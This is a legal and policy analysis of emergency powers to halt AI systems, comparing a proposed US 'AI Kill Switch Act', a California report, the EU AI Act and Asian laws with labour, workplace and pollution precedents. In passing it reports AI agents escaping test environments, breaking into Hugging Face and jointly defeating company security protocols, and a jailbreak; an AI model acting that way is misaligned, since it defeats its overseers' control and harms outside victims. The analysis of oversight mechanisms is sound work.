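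The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary can tell the company to stop the model from producing answers, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. When writing its rules, the department must consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

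Here the bill improves on Taft–Hartley as the Supreme Court read it in 1959. The word "proportionate" would let an AI company argue that blocking one capability was enough, which is close to what Justice Douglas wanted.

An order takes effect as soon as the Secretary issues it. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks by audit or inspection. The Secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it. Taft–Hartley included a similar reporting duty, which presidents mostly ignored.

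A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the bill treats silence as a refusal. The company therefore waits up to

2 days to petition + 5 days for an answer = 7 days

for a decision from the same official who gave the order. It can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, provided it files within 60 days. The bill gives the judges no deadline, so a halt as short as the 18 days in June could be over before they ruled.

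Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is a lot of money, but a very large company might find it cheaper than obeying:

$20 million × 365 days = $7.3 billion a year.

A company that earned more than this from a model would lose more by switching it off than by paying the fines. The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the order. The threat of being held in contempt would probably matter more than the fines.

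The bill has no procedure for lifting an order. The company must keep the weights, so it could restart the model, but the Secretary would not have to tell the company what repair would be good enough. Anthropic was in this position in June.

### California's report

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." In September 2026 he issued an order that, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), revived parts of the bill, including the kill switch. In that order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, as well as agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their companies' security protocols.

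California published the resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond," on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The governor's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

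The report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that the order bind the company while a court reviews it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore get the first chance to act. To prepare for this, developers would have to write containment protocols, have them verified, and show that they can shut their models down.

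Two of the other recommendations would help officials decide when to use the power. One would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days that H.R. 9917 would allow. Fifteen days is slow for an emergency law, because officials cannot respond to an incident that nobody has reported.

The state would also license independent auditors to test models, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The licensed auditors could do part of the work of a Taft–Hartley board of inquiry, probably better than the board could, because after months of testing a model they would already know a lot about it.

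The California report goes further than H.R. 9917 by recommending a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict research inside a company, possibly on a model that no customer has used.

### Europe's two halting powers

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, national market surveillance authorities, which police unsafe products, are responsible for AI systems (Articles 79 to 83). The European Commission is responsible for the general-purpose models that underlie those systems (Article 93).

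A national authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Before issuing an order, the authority normally gives the company at least 10 working days to make its case, but it can skip this step in urgent cases.

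If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If one of them does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified. If it was, every member state must act against the system, and if not, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it. These periods are much shorter for practices that the Act prohibits.

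The remaining articles cover special cases. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system as low-risk, and Article 83 covers formal defects such as missing safety markings. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority can order the company to remove the danger, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it complied.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The request is effectively binding, because a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand extra safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk." But the only stated condition for withdrawing the model altogether is that doing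 so be "necessary and appropriate." That condition is vaguer than anything in Taft–Hartley, and it is odd to attach it to the more drastic step.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but must obey it in the meantime unless the judges suspend it.

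Both powers apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would move most requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. National authorities would have fewer breaches to act on until then, because Article 79 depends on a finding that the system breaks the rules. The package would not delay the duties of general-purpose model providers in the same way, so Article 93 is the more important power for a frontier model.

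### South Korea and Vietnam

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is the closest foreign equivalent to an emergency button. The head of a central government agency can ask a company to carry out an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. This trigger is narrower than "national health or safety" because it covers only physical harm, but broader because danger to one person is enough.

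Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. When a serious incident happens, Article 12 requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension, withdrawal or fresh assessment "when necessary." A fresh assessment might be a way for a system to return to service, but the article does not make passing it a condition for restarting.

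### The powers side by side

| Power | Who orders | Trigger | Target | When it binds | How long | Review | How operation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taft–Hartley emergency injunction | Federal judge, at the president's request | Actual or threatened stoppage that imperils national health or safety | Strike or lockout | When the judge signs | 80 days | Appeals court, then Supreme Court | Work resumes under the order; once it ends, either side may stop work again |
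| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Large commercial AI systems | At once | No limit | Secretary within 7 days; appeals court | No procedure |
| California report (proposal) | State | Emergency in which a company fails to contain its system | Dangerous AI systems | At once | No limit announced | Court, while the order binds | No procedure announced |
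| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | Risk to health, safety or rights, plus a breach of the Act | AI systems on the market | By the authority's deadline, at most 15 working days | No limit | Other member states and Commission; courts | After corrective action |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | General-purpose models | When the Commission decides | No limit | EU courts | No procedure, though commitments can end the case |
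| South Korea, Article 60 | Head of a central agency | Urgent harm to life or body | AI technology and services | On request, unless the company has a justifiable reason | No limit | None in the article | No procedure |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Competent state authority | Serious incident, "when necessary" | AI systems | On the authority's demand | No limit | None in the article | Possible reassessment |

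The columns for duration and resumption have the most gaps. Legislators have thought much more about who should be able to stop an AI system than about how a stop should end. A labour injunction needs no test for restarting, because people go back to work on the day the judge signs it, but a halted model stays off until somebody decides that it is safe. Most of these texts give no criteria for that decision.

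### How rare are such powers?

Perez looked for binding stop requirements in forty AI governance instruments and found them in seven. The sample consisted of instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. It excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes.

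The survey includes provisions that let someone order the interruption of a system or service, or that require someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. It also includes orders to stop breaking the law if obeying them might mean ending the service. It excludes cutting off only one user. The survey covers only enacted instruments, some not yet in force, so H.R. 9917 is not among the seven.

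The seven are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. They vary. The California law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence to use its system in certain cases, which is quite different from a government order to halt a system.

"Seven of forty" also makes the law look thinner than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on chatbots, mostly companion chatbots, which Perez counted one by one. At least nine more are voluntary documents, such as the OECD's AI principles and Microsoft's internal standard, and could not have contained a binding requirement. Leaving out both groups gives

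40 − 13 − 9 = 18 instruments,

and seven of those 18, or 39 percent, have a binding stop of some kind.

Perez is more pessimistic about who can stop a system while it is running. Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law target the running system, while the others cut off a service or a customer's access to it. Perez argues that even in the EU only private parties hold this power, because the Act gives the "stop button" to the business using the system and the person overseeing it.

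Perez's point seems too strict. The EU Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system, and national authorities can order recalls. For a hosted system, disabling its use is nearly the same as stopping it. The point is stronger for software that customers run on their own computers, where a recall order to the provider may not stop anything.

### The arguments over the American proposals

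Supporters mostly argue that nobody in the US government has clear legal power to act. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu called it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the federal government have "the clear authority and process" to use it. Moran said AI should keep advancing but people must keep the ability to control what they build. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill is for systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

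The advocacy group ARI had made a more careful version of this case eight months earlier in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which criticised California's 2025 transparency law for having no emergency response. ARI argued that standards and disclosure work slowly, and that a government which learns of a catastrophe "occurring or imminently about to occur" has to be able to move fast. This is a good argument for a halting power, but H.R. 9917 would satisfy only the "occurring" half, because the Secretary has to wait for an incident.

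Newsom argues for a state power on the grounds that Washington has left a gap in regulation. He accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." The criticism was fair about the lack of a federal statute, but less fair about the administration's conduct, since it had taken two of Anthropic's models offline five months earlier.

One objection to shutdown orders is that they could disrupt businesses that depend on a model, as TechRepublic warned in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill partly addresses this. It mentions backup systems and earlier versions, but only as things for the department to consider when it writes its rules, and the required warning to users may arrive after the model has been shut down.

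*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI trade blog post for risk managers, also objects that California's "emergency" trigger depends on judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure what counts. The objection is fair, but a better trigger is hard to write. H.R. 9917's only measurable trigger, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, is easy to apply but is met only after people have been harmed.

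Newsom raised another objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. H.R. 9917 uses a $100 million threshold much like the one he rejected. The annual update would let the department correct that threshold, but it would also give an official more say over who falls under the law.

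The companies have said little about the shutdown power itself. OpenAI did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about the House bill. Anthropic welcomed the California report for advancing discussion of matters such as independent evaluation, but that was not an endorsement of a state kill switch.

### Where the proposals stand

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. H.R. 9917 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which looks very unlikely. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to start again with a new bill.

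A newer House proposal may replace it. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which they had not yet introduced. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." That wording would let officials act before anyone was hurt, as ARI wanted. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

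California's recommendations are not yet a bill. Legislators can propose one when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law."

Congress could still take away California's shutdown power. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If Congress passed that version, California might lose that power before ever using it.

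## Should a judge approve the halt before it takes effect?

A judge should usually approve a halt before it takes effect. The exception is when a system is already doing serious harm. An official's order could then bind at once, but it would lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it. Under Taft–Hartley, a halt binds nobody until a judge approves it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official's halt would bind immediately and a judge would review it afterwards. American safety law already uses both approaches.

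### Dangerous workplaces and dirty air

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires a court order before the government can close a dangerous workplace. Under 29 U.S.C. 662, if an inspector finds a danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before the ordinary enforcement process can remove it, he must warn the workers and the employer and tell them that he is recommending court action. He cannot close the workplace himself, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal judge to do it. An order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

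If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, the Act also lets a worker at risk sue to compel the Secretary to do so. Taft–Hartley gives nobody a similar right against the president.

Congress considered letting Labor Department officials shut down plants on their own but decided against it, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). In that case, two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse in such circumstances, so they can escape danger before a judge acts. But people whose computers an AI agent is attacking may not know the agent exists. Hugging Face did detect and stop the July break-in, Perez notes, but without knowing where it came from.

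A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger orders the miners out immediately, without first getting a judge's approval. They stay out until an inspector decides that the danger has gone. An explosion underground can kill dozens of people at once, which is probably why Congress gave mine inspectors a power it refused to give factory inspectors.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act combines the two designs. The Environmental Protection Agency can ask a federal court to stop pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. Before doing either, it must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate.

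The original 1970 version allowed only the lawsuit, but a lawsuit could be quick. In November 1971, stagnant air trapped industrial smoke over Birmingham, Alabama. A federal judge signed an order in the middle of the night against 23 companies, then lifted it within two days, after the weather changed.

The agency used its own power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with oil droplets after restarting that year. It ordered the refinery to stop for up to 60 days and filed a lawsuit in July, just before the order ran out. Filing the suit matters because it extends the order by another 14 days even if the judge has not yet ruled:

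60 days + 14 days = 74 days.

The agency can therefore shut down a polluter for nearly as long as a cooling-off period before any judge has to approve the order. When Congress gave the agency this power in 1977, an order lapsed after 24 hours unless the agency went to court. Congress lengthened this to 60 days in 1990, which suggests that it had come to think one day was too short.

### What a judge normally asks

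When no special statute applies, a federal judge decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction using the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party seeking the injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

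In *Winter*, environmental groups challenged the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, which they said injured whales and other marine mammals. A lower court had granted an injunction on the "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court said a possibility was not enough. It also held, relying heavily on sworn statements by senior officers, that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals.

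Taft–Hartley replaces these four questions with its two findings, one on the breadth of the stoppage and one on its danger. The government does not have to show that it will probably win a case against the union, because the union need not have broken any law. The judge also does not weigh the hardship to the strikers. In 1959, Frankfurter and Harlan read the Act to mean that Congress had already weighed it.

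An AI statute modeled on Taft–Hartley could stop a company that had obeyed every rule. That may be necessary, because a developer can release something dangerous without breaking any current rule. But a judge would then have no legal violation to look for and would have to decide on the evidence of danger alone.

The choice of design also determines who has to satisfy the *Winter* test. Under a court-first power without special findings, the government has to persuade the judge to stop the system. Under an order-first power, the company would ordinarily have to persuade the judge to suspend the order, which would be hard after *Winter* with national security officials swearing that the danger is real.

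### Florida and California sue OpenAI

Several states have sued OpenAI under existing laws, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida and California have also challenged how the company develops new models. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and breaches of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

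The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's online privacy. In July, Florida asked the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, to send it back, arguing that all its claims rested on Florida law (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). The case had evidently returned to state court by 28 September, when the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction.

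In its motion, Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*). It also asks the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent, and prohibit misleading claims about safety. The motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language.

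Florida cites as evidence the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites, and press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

Florida's cleverest argument is that OpenAI has already endorsed the order. The motion says AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that developers pace their work and accept outside evaluators, and Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. But agreeing to slow down along with one's competitors is very different from agreeing to stop alone. OpenAI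 replied that it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company."

The request to halt development looks weak under the ordinary test. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents about ChatGPT could order it to stop misleading them, but that finding would not by itself justify a ban on building new models. The nuisance claim fits the request better because it concerns danger to the public. But OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It could argue that the pause made an urgent order unnecessary, and Florida could reply that the company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

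Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed Florida's motion as under deliberation in mid-November. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, more than nine weeks after Florida filed the motion. In 1967, the Avco strikers were under a court order within a day of walking out, largely because the judge had much less to decide.

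California's suit, filed on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, focuses on how OpenAI tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

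The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to end the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, along with restitution and any profits from the violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be

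80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. But on the simple count, only the injunction and the loss of profits would worry a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage, and California does not appear to have asked for a temporary order while it continues.

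If it did ask, it would have an easier task than a private plaintiff. Since 1983, California courts have presumed that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a government body will probably prove a breach of a law that provides for an injunction. OpenAI could still try to rebut that presumption.

The suit shows that ordinary law can reach conduct that the AI Kill Switch Act might exempt, since the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It also shows how hard it is to prove a case when the company holds the evidence. California served a subpoena on 30 September and, according to its complaint, OpenAI mostly returned public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Two days after suing, California published its recommendation for a state shutdown power.

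### The drilling ban that a judge blocked

Judges can also block a halt that an official has already ordered, as happened after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. On 28 May, while oil was still pouring from the well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in more than 500 feet of water. It stopped work on 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the drilling industry, sued along with other companies.

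Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction against the moratorium on 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He accepted that the disaster was terrible and that the department had to respond. But he thought it had not explained why one failed well meant there was an immediate danger on every other rig. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He also criticised the department's safety report for giving the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only its safety recommendations.

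Three weeks later, Salazar replaced the moratorium with one that had a longer explanation. The new moratorium applied to rigs with certain kinds of equipment instead of rigs in deep water, but it covered nearly the same rigs. The department lifted it on 12 October. Although the companies had won in court after 25 days, the two moratoriums together lasted about four and a half months, and the department did not approve a new well of the affected kind until the end of February 2011.

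Feldman held the department in contempt for reimposing the ban and ordered it to pay the companies' legal fees. A divided appeals court reversed him in an opinion finalized in 2013. The majority reasoned that the injunction had prohibited the department from enforcing the May moratorium but had not clearly prohibited it from making a new decision, so the department could reimpose the ban that way without disobeying the order.

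An AI statute could prevent a repeat of the second moratorium by barring a new order on the same facts without a judge's approval. Feldman's demand for individual findings needs some adjustment for software. Two oil rigs can have different crews and equipment, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in one is normally a flaw in all. Halting every copy is therefore closer to grounding one type of aircraft than to stopping deepwater drilling across the Gulf.

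His reasoning applies fully to a halt that covers other companies' models because one company's model failed. Those models have different weights and safeguards, so the government should have to produce evidence about each. A shared weakness could justify a wider order, but the government would have to show that the models share it.

### The cost of each mistake

A power to stop something can fail because nobody uses it or because somebody uses it without good reason. Perez illustrates both failures with an escalator. In February 2026, a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders walked past without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can make other riders fall.

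A court-first power makes it more likely that a dangerous system keeps running while the judge decides. An order-first power makes it more likely that a safe system is offline while the company tries to get it back. An invented example shows what decides between them. Suppose that:

- a dangerous system does $10 million of harm an hour;
- halting any system costs its users and owner $1 million an hour;
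- a judge asked for permission in advance takes 48 hours, and always decides correctly;
- half of all alarms are false.

When the alarm is real, an order-first power stops the system 48 hours earlier. Each of those hours saves $10 million of harm but loses $1 million of service, so the average gain per alarm is

0.5 × ($10 million − $1 million) × 48 = $216 million.

When the alarm is false, an order-first power takes a safe system offline until a judge lifts the order. If that also takes 48 hours, the average cost per alarm is

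0.5 × $1 million × 48 = $24 million.

Acting first is clearly better on these numbers. But suppose that the review takes 18 days, or 432 hours, as long as Anthropic's models were under the June controls. The cost of false alarms rises to

0.5 × $1 million × 432 = $216 million,

which exactly cancels the gain. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of false alarm.

| Share of alarms that are false | Gain from stopping real dangers 48 hours sooner | Cost of false alarms, 48-hour review | Cost of false alarms, 18-day review |
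|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $346 million | $10 million | $86 million |
| 50% | $216 million | $24 million | $216 million |
| 90% | $43 million | $43 million | $389 million |

Letting the government order a halt before a judge approves it works better than requiring approval first if the review afterwards is quick, unless at least nine in ten alarms are false. If the review is slow, ordering the halt first works worse once more than half of the alarms are false. The speed of the review therefore matters about as much as the accuracy of the alarms.

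The rate of harm matters even more. If the dangerous system did only $2 million of harm an hour, and half of all alarms were false, acting first would gain $24 million, so it would break even with a 48-hour review and lose badly with an 18-day one. The June jailbreak probably belongs in this range, if Anthropic is right that other public models could do the same thing. At $1 billion an hour, acting first would be better even with an 18-day review, unless more than 99 percent of alarms were false.

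However, the rate of real harm varies from hour to hour. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. A judge who took 48 hours would have approved a halt when the attack was four-fifths over. But a faster official would not have helped much either, because OpenAI did not know the attackers were its own agents.

The assumption that judges always decide correctly is also generous. Courts granted nearly every Taft–Hartley request, and a judge who approves everything adds a delay without catching any mistakes. But having to go to court may discourage officials from bringing weak cases, an effect that would not show up in the success rate. An official who can halt a model by letter has less reason to hesitate, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher under an order-first power than a court-first one.

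### A short order that lapses unless a judge confirms it

These numbers favour a compromise in which an official can halt a system at once, but the order expires after, say, 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. On the original assumptions, it would keep the whole $216 million gain, because the judge needs only 48 hours to confirm a justified halt. A false alarm could never keep a system offline for more than 72 hours, so the average cost would be at most

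0.5 × $1 million × 72 = $36 million,

a sixth of the cost of an 18-day halt.

With automatic expiry, the system would also return to service if nobody acted, so the government would have to prepare its evidence quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal and the company stays offline. The government controls when it files a lawsuit, so filing alone should not extend the order, although it does under the Clean Air Act.

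The most serious objection is that 72 hours may be too short for a judge to understand the evidence. A rushed judge might confirm the order out of caution, leaving the company little better off than before. But if the danger is real, it would be worse for the halt to lapse while a harmful agent was still at work. The statute could let the judge extend the halt once, for a few days, after hearing from both sides and perhaps from an independent expert. The Birmingham case and the 2002 port lockout suggest that a judge can at least start work within hours.

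Letting the government order a short halt before a judge approves it makes sense only when a system is already doing harm or is about to. There is usually time for a hearing when the fear is that the next model will be too dangerous to release, or that a laboratory is training models carelessly. Florida's request to stop OpenAI's development therefore belongs before a judge, however slow the court has been. An immediate order makes sense for an agent that has escaped from a test, even if the company has never sold it, because people outside the laboratory are already exposed to it.

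## What can a halt order reach when the hazard is software, and what else does it stop?

A halt order can reach the company that runs a model and the firms that help run it. It does little about a stolen copy whose holder nobody can find, or about foreign users who have already downloaded the weights. It also takes a working service away from people who depend on it, whereas a Taft–Hartley injunction restores one.

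### Whom an injunction binds

An injunction is an order to particular people. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, limits it to the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. The order binds these people only if they have received actual notice of it.

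Courts apply this limit strictly. In *National Spiritual Assembly v. National Spiritual Assembly of, et al* (2010), the Seventh Circuit considered an injunction that a Bahá'í organisation had won against a breakaway group in 1966. Decades later, the organisation tried to enforce it against other believers who had not been parties to the case. The courts refused, because the organisation could not show that these people were closely enough tied to the original group.

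Unions fit the rule well. A union has officers whom a court can name and members whom it can notify. Workers strike together, so nearly everyone who disobeys is acting in concert with the union, and anyone can see whether work has resumed. Even when the coal miners disobeyed in 1950, the government knew who they were and where they worked.

An AI company also has officers and an address. How much an order against it achieves depends on who else has the weights.

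### A hosted model

The government can order the company that hosts a model to stop offering it, and the model stops answering within hours, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. An inspector can check compliance by sending the model a question. If use inside the company is also dangerous, the order should cover that too, because an order only to stop offering the model would leave employees free to run it.

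Stopping a model from answering may not stop an agent that uses it. Perez lists six places to interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the AI company stops the model from answering, the agent's program keeps running on the customer's server and may carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer shuts down the program, the model is still available to everyone else. Neither step recalls emails the agent has already sent or reverses payments it has already made.

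A company may also not realise that its own system is the source of the trouble. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not at first recognise them as the source.

### The same model on a partner's cloud

Many AI companies also sell their models through cloud providers, which run the models on their own machines. An order that names only the developer might leave the provider's copy running, unless the provider counts as acting in concert with the developer.

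The case summarised in Lexplug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* suggests that a halt order would also bind a company that helps deliver the software. Record companies had obtained a restraining order against the operators of a music site. CloudFlare directed visitors to the site and delivered its pages, and it kept doing so after it learned of the order. Judge Nathan held that CloudFlare was in active concert with the operators, so the order bound it too.

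An injunction against the people who posted something may not reach a host that merely leaves it online. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (Midpage, 2010), a family had an injunction requiring the people who had posted defamatory material to remove it. They did not respond, and the trial court declined to enforce the order against the website's host and manager. The appeals court agreed, because the host had done nothing new to help them after the order.

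A cloud provider that keeps running a halted model looks much more like CloudFlare, because it does new work for every answer. The government should still name the main partners in its petition, so that a court doesn't have to decide later, at a contempt hearing, whether the order binds them. The partners could also tell the judge which customers would lose service.

As Perez points out, the EU AI Act can shift the duty to act from a high-risk system's original provider to a firm that is less able to stop the system. A company that puts its own name on the system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its legal provider. The original provider loses that status even if it still runs the underlying model.

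If the partner's business and data centre are abroad, an American judge has less power over the partner. The judge can order the developer to end the partner's licence, but a partner that has a copy of the weights can physically keep running them.

Firms sometimes cooperate without an order. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which appeared in 2008. But Perez quotes one participant who recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

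### Stolen and privately copied weights

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A court can issue an order against people it cannot identify, as an English judge did in 2011 to stop the spread of intimate images from a woman's missing phone. But someone who steals a frontier model is unlikely to come forward and obey.

A former employee with a private copy is easier to find, but an order against the old employer may not bind that person. In *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff*, the 1930 decision behind Rule 65's limits, Judge Learned Hand refused to hold a man in contempt for what he did after leaving the enjoined business and setting up on his own. The government would have to sue the former employee separately.

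Running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so the government could also look for the data centre where the copy is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready such measures are. They see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres. Making models run only on particular chips would make a stolen copy hard to use, but they give this measure their lowest rating, for technologies without a working prototype. None of the forty legal instruments in Perez's survey covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system runs on.

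Even a company that wants to cooperate will have trouble proving that no copy remains. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, finalised a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app developer. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition without asking users, except in three US states and the European Union, and had kept photos it had promised to delete.

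The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete both the photos and the models it had trained on them, because deleting only the photos would have left the company with the models. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models, and it had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC promised to make that report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

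The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2024. It had 45 days to delete the images it had collected for facial recognition and any models derived from them, with a sworn statement again serving as proof. The order also barred the chain from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Its chief executive must certify compliance every year, according to the FTC. Outside assessors must review its information security, but that is different from checking that nobody has kept a model.

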